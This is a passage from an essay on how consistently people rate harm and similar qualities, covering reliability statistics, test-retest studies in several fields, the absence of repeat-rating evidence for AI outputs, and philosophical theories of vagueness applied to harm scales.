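Rounding conventions matter most in the upper rows. At a reliability of 0.8, Minitab would round 2.8 down to two categories, while the strata formula gives three. At 0.5, Fisher (1992), in *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics*, lists one level, while Wright and Masters round up to two. *Reliability and separation of measures*, the guide to the Rasch program Winsteps, allows for this by giving ranges of one or two levels at 0.5, two or three at 0.8, and three or four at 0.9.

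By rearranging the gauge formula, we find that raters can distinguish all *L* values of a scale only if its reliability is at least *L*² / (*L*² + 2). A scale with five values needs a reliability of 0.93, one with ten needs 0.98, and a slider with 101 would need 0.9998.

Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.98 requires the standard error to fall by more than half if the responses stay the same. The rater in the example would have to reduce it from 0.78 points to 0.32, and rounding to whole numbers alone can cause an error nearly that large. A reliability of 0.90 is high for behavioural research, but it lets raters tell apart only about four levels of harm.

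Some published reliabilities are far lower. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health on several factors, and the pooled intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.269. That corresponds to 0.9 distinct categories, so a score from an unspecified expert can't reliably divide the responses even into better and worse. The average of all three experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.556 on the best factor, which still corresponds to fewer than two categories. These figures count disagreement between experts as error, and the paper attributes much of that disagreement to different clinical principles. Each expert may be able to tell several levels apart by their own standards, but establishing that would require a retest.

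### A correlation misses a constant shift

Suppose the rater in the example had been stricter in the second session and scored every response one point higher. The correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 0.89. The standard deviation of the differences would still be 1.10, so the standard error calculated from it would not change either. Only the average difference would change, from −0.1 to 0.9.

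One remedy is to add the variance between sessions to the error, as *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* does. In the shifted example, that variance is 0.34 and the remaining error variance is 0.61. The standard error becomes √0.95, or 0.97 points, and the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.2 to 2.7. The absolute agreement form of the intraclass correlation also registers the shift, and gives 0.84. (With only two sessions, the estimate of the variance between them rests on a single difference, so it is very rough.)

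*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating studies, calls the error that excludes such shifts relative error and the error that includes them absolute error. The relative error, 0.78, is the right standard error for comparing two responses scored in the same session. Comparing a response scored in March with one scored in June, or any score with a fixed cut-off, requires the absolute error, 0.97.

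Raters' average scores can differ enough to make two statistics from the same data look contradictory. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored teams' creative proposals, and the correlations between their team scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that counts differences in raters' averages as disagreement, was close to zero. The most severe rater averaged 3.05 and the most lenient averaged 5.36.

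### Kappa depends on how common each category is

Researchers who use yes/no labels often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the rate of agreement for agreement expected by chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). If nearly every item belongs in one category, chance agreement is high, and kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most ratings fall into one category. In its example, two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no". Kappa rose to 0.77 with the same number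 of disagreements. A harm benchmark in which 3% of responses are unsafe will tend to have a much lower kappa than a balanced one, even if the raters are equally careful. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each category. In the original data, it was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no", so the examiners mainly had trouble agreeing on which eyes were unhealthy.

Another fault of ordinary kappa on longer scales is that it counts a change from 6 to 7 as just as bad as a change from 1 to 10. The rater in the example repeated only two of ten scores exactly, so ordinary kappa is 0.10. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, is 0.89 for the same scores. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this version estimates the intraclass correlation. It therefore also depends on how widely the items are spread.

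### A wider range of items inflates the count

The number of levels depends on the spread of the items, just as reliability does, so a scale can have higher reliability than another despite a larger error. In a study by Vaz and colleagues, 12-year-olds in Perth, Australia, completed a social skills questionnaire twice, four weeks apart. Boys' assertion scores had a larger standard error than girls' empathy scores (1.52 points compared with 1.37), but also higher reliability (0.77 compared with 0.53), because the boys differed more from one another.

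Gauge studies have the same problem. iSixSigma's *case study use category resolution to assess gage rr results* describes one gauge that looked much better than it was because its test parts varied too widely. Another appeared to distinguish only two categories because its test parts were too similar.

Pooling unlike tasks also widens the range. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, combined 150 items from six benchmarks and found that panels of human raters and panels of AI judges were both highly reliable. But the AI judges agreed much less within the benchmarks for open-ended writing. The pooled figure partly reflects differences between the benchmarks, which don't help someone who wants to compare two summaries.

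The standard error changes much less than reliability does from one set of items to another, provided the items are about equally hard to judge. An evaluator can therefore take the standard error from the retest and the true SD from the responses that raters will score. If the rater in the example judged borderline responses with a true SD of 1 point, *G* would be 1 / 0.78, or 1.29, and the formulas would give about two levels. The smallest detectable difference would still be 2.2 points.

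### The error varies along the scale

Suppose a rater's standard error is 0.4 points below 3 and above 8 on a ten-point scale, and 1.2 points in between. If each step is three standard errors, each two-point end has room for 1.7 steps, while the five-point middle has room for only 1.4. If responses are spread evenly, the overall standard error is about 0.93. An evaluator who used that figure would calculate 1.8 steps in the middle, overestimating how finely the rater can distinguish levels of harm in the region where most cut-offs lie.

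A common check is whether the size of the differences between sessions rises or falls with the size of the measurement. *Repeatability of Blood Gas Parameters, Pco2 Gap, and Pco2 Gap* tests this with a rank correlation. That works for errors that grow steadily, but if errors rise towards the middle of the scale and then fall, the correlation can be near zero. Calculating a separate standard error for each band of items is safer. Each standard error is √(Σd²/2n), where d is the difference between an item's two ratings and n is the number of items in the band. This formula also counts any shift between sessions as error. Ten items are too few to calculate separate standard errors this way.

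A small standard error near the end of a scale can also be misleading. If a rater gives 10 to every severe response in both sessions, the standard error there is zero and the formulas would give perfect resolution, even though the rater hasn't distinguished any of those responses from the others. The evaluator should therefore check how many different scores the rater uses in each band.

### Reliability for raters is not reliability for items

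A reliability coefficient measures how well scores distinguish particular things, but its name often doesn't specify which things. Psychologists mostly want to distinguish people, so standard software expects a table with people in the rows and questions in the columns. With harm data, it's easy to put the raters in the rows because they are the people, but the coefficient then measures how well the scores distinguish raters rather than responses.

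Suppose 50 raters score ten equally mild responses, and the strict raters give mostly 3s while the lenient ones give mostly 1s. Cronbach's alpha, the most common reliability statistic for questionnaires, will be close to 1 if each row of the data is a rater, because the scores separate strict raters from lenient ones, but close to 0 if each row is a response, because the scores don't separate the responses. Only the second figure is relevant to how many levels of harm raters can tell apart. Rasch programs report separate reliabilities for raters and responses. According to Winsteps, low separation between raters is the better result, since raters should ideally be interchangeable.

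Many safety evaluations aim to compare AI systems rather than distinguish individual responses. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a benchmark in which three annotators rated the emojis that AI systems produced for 290 sentences. Differences between sentences accounted for 18.8% of the variation in ratings, and differences between AI systems for 0.7%. The reliability of the systems' average scores was 0.336, which corresponds to one distinct category, so the benchmark could not even separate the systems into better and worse. When the researchers left out one annotator at a time, one system's rank ranged from first to last.

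## What happens when people rate the same item again

Few researchers have collected the repeat ratings that these calculations need. Their studies mainly involved people labelling offensive text, scoring software flaws, judging moral dilemmas or valuing states of health. In most of these studies, people were far less consistent than a ten-point scale requires, although a few careful raters did much better.

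### Labelling offensive text

In *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) labelled the four sets of 50 divisive texts twice, two weeks apart. Another 14 started but dropped out. In one task, they labelled texts as offensive or not. In the others, they judged whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to anything.

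| Task | Options | Matched own earlier label | Matched another person's label | Disagreement with self, relative to disagreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence follows | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Whether a phrase refers | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |

Someone who picked between two labels at random would match their own earlier choice half the time, so the 74.4% agreement rate for offence is about midway between guessing and perfect consistency. On that task, the crowdworkers contradicted their own earlier labels about four-fifths as often as they contradicted other people's. With only one round of labels, the researchers could easily have attributed all the disagreement to differences of opinion. The exact ratio is uncertain with only 16 raters, but they were all similarly consistent,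 so it doesn't depend on one or two careless people.

Of the 56 papers with such checks that *Consistency is Key* found among over 80,000, more than half were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. (Many of the 80,000 had no need for such a check.)

The hate speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues found almost the same consistency. Its 22 bilingual crowdworkers repeated 74.5% of their labels on 96 texts, and any two of them agreed on 64.2%. Cohen's kappa was 0.49 for self-agreement and 0.29 for agreement between raters. The researchers had not picked these texts for being divisive, so the low figure in the other experiment can't be due only to the choice of hard items.

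The rater who repeated only 20% of the labels was far below the 50% expected from guessing. This rater may have mixed up the two options on one occasion, or gone from calling most texts hateful to calling few of them hateful. Without this rater, the average would be 77%. The group's majority label was more consistent than individual raters' labels, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts.

Some raters are much more consistent. In *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the main annotator relabeled 500 comments from French online forums, half of them toxic. The annotator gave the same answer for 98% of the toxic comments and 97% of the others. These figures count "yes" and "maybe yes" as the same answer, and the annotator was unsure about nearly 10% of the comments. Consistency on a scale with four separate options could therefore have been lower.

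In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), the five authors relabelled 100 randomly chosen posts themselves. Two gave each post a single label (offensive, normal or undecided) and matched their earlier choice 91% of the time. The other three gave each post three labels and repeated the task at least a week later. Under the strict label, any offensive word made the whole post offensive. The relaxed label allowed for context, and raters chose the third as if the speaker belonged to the group under discussion. On average, these three raters agreed with their earlier labels 86% of the time for the strict label and 89% for each of the others, so the most mechanical rule did not produce the most consistent labels. One of them reached 99% on the strict label, so the other two averaged only about 80%. Arhin and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from so few people.

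Several things may explain the gap between these figures and the crowdworkers' 74%. The French comments were probably easier to judge, since two annotators agreed on 90% of them, which is more than the crowdworkers agreed with themselves. The instructions also differed. Abercrombie and colleagues wanted to capture personal perspectives, so they gave their raters a short definition and two examples. Arhin and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines and applied these themselves. They also knew they were testing their own consistency, which gave them a reason to be careful and perhaps to recall earlier answers. Finally, a single annotator may be unusually consistent, like the crowdworker who repeated 92% of the labels.

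Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Supervision probably matters. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.89 for more closely supervised experts who looked for abuse in people's conversations with chatbots.

A simple model shows what these percentages would mean for a harm scale. Suppose a rater privately scores each text for harm and calls it hateful if the score exceeds a cut-off. If the scores are bell-shaped and the cut-off is in the middle, then

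share of labels repeated = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the test–retest correlation of the private scores. Self-agreement of 74.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.70, which is enough for about two levels of harm. Self-agreement of 91% corresponds to 0.96, which is enough for about seven, though that figure comes from two people. A difference of 16 percentage points on a yes/no task can therefore decide whether a ten-point scale is hopeless or only somewhat too fine. (The model doesn't suit the French sample, because a mixture of half toxic and half harmless comments is unlikely to be bell-shaped.)

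### Scoring the severity of software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which Wunder and colleagues studied, scores security flaws from 0.0 to 10.0, and companies use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The scale has 101 possible values, as many as a slider from 0 to 100. Evaluators answer eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attack requires someone other than the attacker to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The score determines the flaw's severity class: none (0.0), low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 and above).

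Nine months after the main survey, 59 professionals scored two of their four flaws again.

| Flaw | Evaluators | Same class | Lower class | Higher class | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| An attacker can store malicious code on a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Opening a malformed document triggers a fault in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
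| A website lacks a protective setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |

Over a third of the evaluators changed the severity class of even the most consistently scored flaw. Of the 51 changes, 27 were upward and 24 downward, so they had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient as a group.

The changes were also spread widely, with 40 of the 59 people (68%) changing the class of at least one flaw. If every evaluator had been equally likely to change the class of a given flaw, and had judged the two flaws independently, about 19 would have kept the same class for both, and 19 did. With two flaws per person this is a weak test, but it gives no sign that a few careless evaluators caused most of the inconsistency.

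Changing one answer can move a flaw into another severity class. A typical flaw that lets an attacker put malicious code on a web page, with limited effects on the secrecy and accuracy of data, scores 6.1 (medium) if the evaluator decides that the attack requires action by the victim and 7.2 (high) if not. In the main survey, 58% of evaluators said that a stored attack of this kind does require such action. That answer is correct under the official guidance, because the victim has to visit the page, but about 30% of the evaluators had never read the guidance. The formula gives a score to one decimal place, but an evaluator who is unsure about this question can't judge severity that precisely.

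Evaluators can also decide on a score first and then choose answers that produce it. One participant in the main survey described choosing an arbitrary answer about the type of attack to force a low score. In such cases, the final number reflects an overall impression, even though it appears to come from eight separate judgements.

These results are limited evidence about noise because some of the repeated flaws were unusually contentious, and nine months is long enough for people to learn more about a type of flaw or adopt a new employer's conventions. The counts of class changes also don't show how far the scores moved, since going from 6.9 to 7.0 changes the class but going from 4.0 to 6.9 doesn't. They therefore can't be used to calculate a standard error of measurement.

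### Judging moral dilemmas

Like harm scores, moral judgements depend partly on the rater's values, so they are a closer comparison than technical ratings. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) analysed answers from 288 people, most of them British, who judged six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save five others. Participants rated the act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names in the second round to make the stories harder to recognise.

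The test–retest correlation averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, and the changed ratings moved by an average of 1.93 points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched between favouring and opposing the sacrifice. Only 5% of participants repeated all six ratings exactly, and 54% reversed their verdict on at least one dilemma.

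The published figures are enough for an estimate of the standard error of measurement. The ratings that didn't change contribute nothing to the average squared change. For the other 49%, the average squared change equals the square of the mean size (1.93) plus the square of its standard deviation (1.28):

average squared change = 0.49 × (1.93² + 1.28²) = 2.63

standard error = √(2.63 / 2) = 1.15 points

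smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √2.63 = 3.2 points

Since participants gave whole numbers, two ratings by the same person would have to differ by at least four points to pass the 95% test, and the largest possible difference on this scale is six. If a rater's scores were spread evenly over all seven points, their standard deviation would be 2. Subtracting the error variance would leave a true SD of 1.64 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.43, so this rater could distinguish about two levels.

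The estimate assumes that the average rating didn't drift between the rounds, but even a drift of half a point would reduce the standard error only to 1.09. It also assumes that participants' views stayed the same for the week, so that every change counts as error. If some people changed their minds for good reasons, the true error is smaller, although the follow-up in Study 1b suggests that such changes were a minority. The estimate pools six dilemmas, whose separate standard errors range from 1.04 to 1.33.

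The 95% test also assumes that the changes follow a bell curve. On a seven-point scale, a rating can move by four points or more only if it crosses the midpoint. Ratings that crossed it moved by 3.56 points on average, so perhaps half of them, or about 7% of all ratings, moved by at least four points. A bell curve with the same spread predicts about 3%. A four-point gap between two ratings may therefore be somewhat weaker evidence than the test implies.

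The correlation of 0.66 is easier to misread than the standard error. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated it across people for one dilemma at a time, so it measures how well the ratings distinguish between people, not between acts. It also depends on how much people differ. The dilemmas "Transplant" and "Baby" have nearly the same standard error (1.04 and 1.08 points), but the correlation is 0.61 for "Transplant" and 0.74 for "Baby" because opinions about "Transplant" varied less.

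The evidence that people are steadier on ordinary moral questions than on dilemmas of this kind, which are meant to be difficult, is weak. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two earlier studies of a questionnaire about general moral principles, in which the test–retest correlations were 0.68 to 0.82 and 0.46 to 0.75. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, directly compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires and found that answers to all three were similarly stable.

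### Choosing between two patients

Consistency seems better in the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues. In the larger experiment, which had ten sessions, participants made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time on divisive pairs and at least 99% of the time on easy ones. The analysis covered the 52 people who gave at least half of the requested answers.

However, this measure gives higher figures than the others. It is the share of a person's answers that went to their more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%. Someone who guessed at random each of the 20 times a pair appeared would score 59% on average. If a person picks patient A eight times out of ten, the measure gives 80%, but two of those ten answers drawn at random would match only 64% of the time. Converting the published averages in this way, with allowance for differences between participants, gives a match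 rate of about 80% for the divisive pairs, which is only a little higher than the crowdworkers' 74% on offensive and hateful text.

In the smaller experiment, which had 19 participants in its analysis, only one of three supposedly divisive pairs split the group. Participants made their usual choice about 90% of the time on that pair and 94% to 95% of the time on the other two.

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people are least consistent when two options seem nearly equal to them. They used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact about a patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add. They then used these weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. A participant's choices were less stable when the two patients in a divisive pair had closer scores (the correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.43).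 The simple model of a lasting value plus error also predicts this, because small errors can reverse the order of two items only if their lasting values are close.

Their second analysis used all the choices instead of only the repeated ones. The researchers trained a separate statistical model on each of a participant's sessions, then used each model to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from different sessions of the same person matched on about 80% to 83% of pairs, depending on the type of model. When the researchers repeated the exercise with an artificial participant who followed fixed rules, the predictions matched on only 89% of pairs. More than half of the mismatch can therefore arise even when a participant is consistent, because each model was trained on only one session.

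### Rating health states from 0 to 100

Health economists ask people to rate how bad it would be to live with various conditions, and sometimes ask them again later. Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues (2011), in *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, provide some of the closest evidence on a 0-to-100 scale. In their study, 24 women who had recently had complicated pregnancies, 30 maternity professionals and 27 laypeople read short descriptions of what happened to a mother and baby. They rated each description by marking a thermometer-like line from 0 (worst imaginable health) to 100 (best imaginable), and rated four of them again after 3 to 16 days.

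The overall intraclass correlation was 0.69, counting a constant shift between occasions as error. It was 0.73 for patients, 0.62 for laypeople and 0.61 for professionals, so expertise brought no visible advantage. With a reliability of 0.69, only about two levels can be distinguished on a scale with 101 values. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 11 points, and two scores would need to differ by 31 points to pass the 95% test.

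Those calculations are rough. Four descriptions can't represent the whole range of severity, and the reliability would have been higher if the study had repeated more extreme ones. The figure of 0.69 may also partly reflect lasting differences between people, in which case it overstates how well one person's scores separate the descriptions.

The same participants valued the descriptions in two other ways. In one, they stated how much of the mother's life in full health they would give up to secure full health for both mother and child. The intraclass correlation for those answers was only 0.46 overall, and 0.24 for the professionals. In the other, they chose the better of two descriptions. They found this easy, but kappa between their first and second choices was 0.25. Kappa and intraclass correlations aren't directly comparable, and the study repeated only a handful of pairs, so these results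 don't establish that choosing is less consistent than rating.

Other health studies are less direct. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon valued health states twice, three to four weeks apart, by stating what risks they would accept to avoid them. The intraclass correlation was 0.667, and the average value hardly changed. They also ranked cards describing the states. All 21 put the best state first both times, but six reversed the order of the two worst cards. One of those cards described the most severe state the system allows, so each of the six made a mistake in at least one ranking, whatever their feelings about illness. People can reliably tell the best state from the rest but may still confuse two very bad ones.

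*Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* reports weak agreement between 79 adolescents' first and second ratings of four health states (Kendall's tau-a between 0.20 and 0.40). For each state, tau-a measures whether the adolescents' ratings stayed in the same order from one occasion to the next, so it has the same limitation as the correlations for the moral dilemmas. An adolescent could rank the four states identically both times and still contribute to a low value.

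### Rating the seriousness of crimes

Studies in which the same people rate the seriousness of the same crimes twice are hard to find. Researchers have asked the public to rate the seriousness of crimes for about a century, sometimes on scales from 0 to 10, but they have mostly studied whether different groups agree.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone had 266 students compare 19 offences in pairs, and used the results to place the offences on a scale. In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) repeated the exercise with 260 students about 70 years later. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.51. Vagrancy was at the bottom both times, but the top offence changed from rape to homicide. The clearest change was in bootlegging, which had seemed worse during Prohibition.

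Stone considers the similarity remarkable, but the correlation is little help in judging whether individual raters would use a harm scale consistently. It compares the averages of two different groups, and averaging removes most individual noise. The groups were also seven decades apart, long enough for law and attitudes to change.

### The missing evidence on AI outputs

There appears to be no published study in which the same people score the same AI outputs for harm on two occasions, though an obscure one may exist. The usual evaluations of AI systems don't include this check. Even the supervised experts with a kappa of 0.89 were judging abuse by chatbot users, not harm in the chatbots' replies.

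The available evidence is about agreement between raters rather than repeat ratings by the same person. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses from several AI models on a five-point harm scale, skipping responses to prompts they had written themselves. The study reports how much the raters agreed, and notes that they judged severe harm inconsistently in responses from one model, Pixtral 12B. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* reports generally strong agreement on a similar scale, and most disagreements were by one step.

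Agreement between raters sets an upper limit on occasion noise, as long as raters' errors are independent. The difference between two people's scores includes both people's random error and any lasting difference in their views, so the random error can't be larger than the total. Suppose pairs of raters on a five-point scale give the same score 60% of the time, differ by one step 35% of the time and differ by two steps 5% of the time. The average squared difference is 0.35 + 4 × 0.05, or 0.55, so the standard error of a single score is at most √(0.55 / 2), or 0.52 points. The true figure might be much lower, but only a retest could show how much. The limit is also an average over all the items, so if many responses are obviously harmless, the errors on borderline ones could be much larger.

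*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that a rating on its questionnaire, which asks how reliable an AI system's answers seem, reports the user's own impression, so nobody else can supply a second rating of the same thing. In its study, 193 people completed 386 evaluations, rating each conversation once, just after it ended. The paper leaves test–retest stability to future work. If a harm score also reports one rater's view, asking the same rater again is the most direct way to measure the score's random error.

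Without such a study, any estimate for AI outputs has to come from neighbouring fields. Results for hateful text, moral dilemmas and health states all suggest that one score from an ordinary rater can separate only about two levels. AI responses could be harder to score consistently, because they are often long and technical, and a rater may notice a dangerous detail one time and miss it the next. They could also be easier, because a typical test set includes many plain refusals and other obviously harmless replies. Consistent scores for those replies would be little evidence that raters score borderline responses consistently.

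## Error, change of mind, or no exact degree of harm

A rater who gives a response 40 and later gives it 60 may have made an error or changed their mind. Or harm may be too vague to have an exact degree, and both scores may be acceptable. The standard error of measurement counts every such change as error around a stable view. But the average of the two scores means something different in each case, and the scores alone are only partial evidence of which case it is.

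### What each explanation predicts

An accidental error in one score doesn't carry over to the next. If a rater's second score is too high by accident, the third will probably be lower, so successive changes tend to go in opposite directions (with a correlation of −0.5 if the errors are independent). Waiting longer between ratings doesn't make the differences between scores larger. Averaging repeated scores works well because the errors partly cancel.

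A real change of view persists in later ratings. If a rater gives a score of 40, reads about a poisoning, and then raises the score to 60, a third score should also be near 60. The average of the three would be about 53, which matches neither the old view nor the new one, so the later scores are a better guide to what the rater now thinks.

Rating errors can easily hide gradual changes of view. Suppose a rater's typical error is 8 points and the rater's views drift by about 6 points a week. The differences between scores given a week apart will have a standard deviation of 12.8 points, and the differences between scores given two weeks apart will have one of 14.1. An evaluator would need roughly 800 pairs of scores at each interval for an 80% chance of detecting this increase in spread.

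If harm is vague, any score from 50 to 70 might suit a response equally well, and a rater might pick a different one each time. The differences between scores would look just like slips. If the rater picks evenly from that range, the average of 25 scores will be close to 60, with a typical error of 1.2 points, but 55 will still be as good an answer as 60. To investigate, researchers can show raters two scores they gave the same response. A rater who slipped should reject one of them, a rater who changed their mind should reject the older one, and a rater who finds the case vague should accept both.

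### Whether reasons explain the changes

In Study 1b of their research on moral dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether participants had changed their minds for reasons. They invited all 288 participants back for a third session, 6 to 8 days after the second, and analysed the answers of 241. They expected reasoned changes to last, to be more common among reflective people, and to appear in participants' own accounts.

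The changes did not generally last. Participants who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again, with an odds ratio of 3.1 for any change and 4.9 for changes that crossed the midpoint. Slips would produce this pattern. If everyone had a settled verdict on each dilemma and gave it 90% of the time, someone whose answer changed between the first two sessions would have a 50% chance of changing it again, compared with 11% for someone whose answer stayed the same. The odds ratio would be about 8. Lasting changes that were equally common for everyone in both weeks would give an odds ratio of 1.

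Measures of open-minded thinking, enjoyment of thinking and cognitive reflection did not predict who changed their ratings, although two of them weakly predicted changes across the midpoint, in opposite directions. In the third session, 16.2% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one. These participants accounted for 16.7% of the changes between the first two sessions and 16.3% of those between the last two, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Even if thinking or discussion explained all their changes, about five-sixths of the total would remain unexplained.

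Ratings also became slightly more consistent. The test–retest correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and the published figures for the last two sessions imply a standard error of about 1.0 points, down from 1.15. Participants may have settled on their views or remembered more of their answers, or less careful participants may have dropped out.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people often misjudge why they changed an answer, and that their short scale for enjoyment of thinking was unreliable. They suggest giving participants arguments against their judgements between sessions, which would test the effect of reasons directly. Their results are still good evidence that most of the changes over those two weeks were not lasting, reasoned changes of mind. But the results don't show whether those changes came from slips or vagueness, because someone who finds a 3 and a 5 equally acceptable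 might also switch between them.

### Evidence of real change in choices between patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a design like Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, with many more people. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the organ. They made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

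On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split. They were also less consistent when they found a pair difficult, took longer to decide, or weighed more facts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not just random noise, but slips alone would also make people less consistent about close decisions.

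Like Boerstler and colleagues, the researchers compared models fitted to each participant's separate sessions. Agreement between a participant's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (the rank correlation was −0.12). Steady random error wouldn't cause this decline, so some participants probably changed how they made decisions.

It is harder to tell why participants changed. Those with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. Another 153 participants were unsteady in both their answers and their fitted models, and the weight they appeared to give each fact shifted a lot. But the measure of this shift adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only increase. A participant with fixed priorities could also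 seem to shift, because each model was fitted to only 60 choices.

AI models trained on this feedback were worse at predicting the choices of unsteady participants. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together. Slips alone could explain these differences, since random answers are unpredictable. But for the unsteady group, models trained on one session also became less accurate on later choices, with a statistically significant decline for three of the four training sessions. Real changes of view would cause this decline, and so would growing carelessness.

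Developers who train a model on harm scores face the same problem. Giving more weight to recent scores makes sense if a rater has changed their mind, but if the rater is getting tired, it trains the model to copy worse judgements. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

### The argument from vagueness

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that further investigation could settle from "absolute" borderline cases, which no investigation could settle. Many difficult harm ratings are the first kind. For example, a chemist could tell an unsure rater whether two products react dangerously. Vagueness remains when the rater knows all the facts and still can't say whether the response counts as harmful.

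An argument against exact harm scores has three premises:

1. "Harmful" has borderline cases, and no sharp line separates harmful responses from the rest.
2. Exact scores draw many sharp lines. If every response has one correct score from 0 to 100, there is a line between responses that deserve at least 62 and those that deserve 61 or less, and there are 99 others like it.
3. Drawing sharp lines through a property that has none misdescribes the property.

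Therefore, exact scores misdescribe harm.

The usual support for premise 1 is the sorites paradox. Suppose an answer about a household chemical has a thousand versions, each with one more trivial detail than the one before. The first is harmless, and the final one is a complete set of instructions for injuring someone. If a single trivial detail never turns a harmless answer into a harmful one, the final version must be harmless too, which is absurd. But the alternative seems to be that one particular trivial detail makes the answer harmful.

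Epistemicists accept that alternative. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we can't know where they are. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, discusses Timothy Williamson's version, the best known, and rejects its argument for precise boundaries. If epistemicists are right, premise 1 is false, and a rater who wavers over a borderline answer may simply not know whether it is correct. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"*, reports that the philosopher Rosanna Keefe faults epistemicists for not explaining how words acquire such exact boundaries or why people never try to find them. Weatherson replies to the first objection that Keefe's own theory doesn't explain how words acquire their imprecise boundaries either.

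Keefe, a supervaluationist, holds that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable ways of making a harm scale precise give an answer scores ranging from 55 to 70. Then "this answer scores at least 50" is true, and "this answer scores at least 60" is neither true nor false. The argument is right that a single exact score would be misleading, but a range would not be.

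One answer can be definitely more harmful than another even when their ranges of acceptable scores overlap. Suppose a second answer repeats the first and adds a dangerous detail. Its acceptable scores run from 58 to 74, and 65 is an acceptable score for either answer. The second answer is still definitely more harmful if every acceptable way of making the scale precise gives it a higher score than the first.

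Every way of making "harmful" precise puts the line somewhere in the series of a thousand answers. Supervaluationism therefore has the awkward consequence that a harmless answer is followed by a harmful one somewhere in the series, but this is not true of any particular pair. Another difficulty is that "acceptable" is vague. The limits of 55 and 70 are too exact, since nothing obvious makes 55 acceptable and 54 unacceptable.

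### Artificial precision

Degree theorists say that "this answer is harmful" can be partly true. In the most common version, truth runs from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and each trivial detail makes the statement only very slightly truer, which explains why the series is puzzling.

But these theories seem to replace vagueness with exact numbers. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (Marra, 2013) traces the objection to Susan Haack, who complained in 1979 that fuzzy logic, a logic with degrees of truth, obliges us to say that a man is tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5. In 2000, Keefe asked what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. The lack of an answer suggests that there is no exact degree, which is a worse problem than not knowing what it is.

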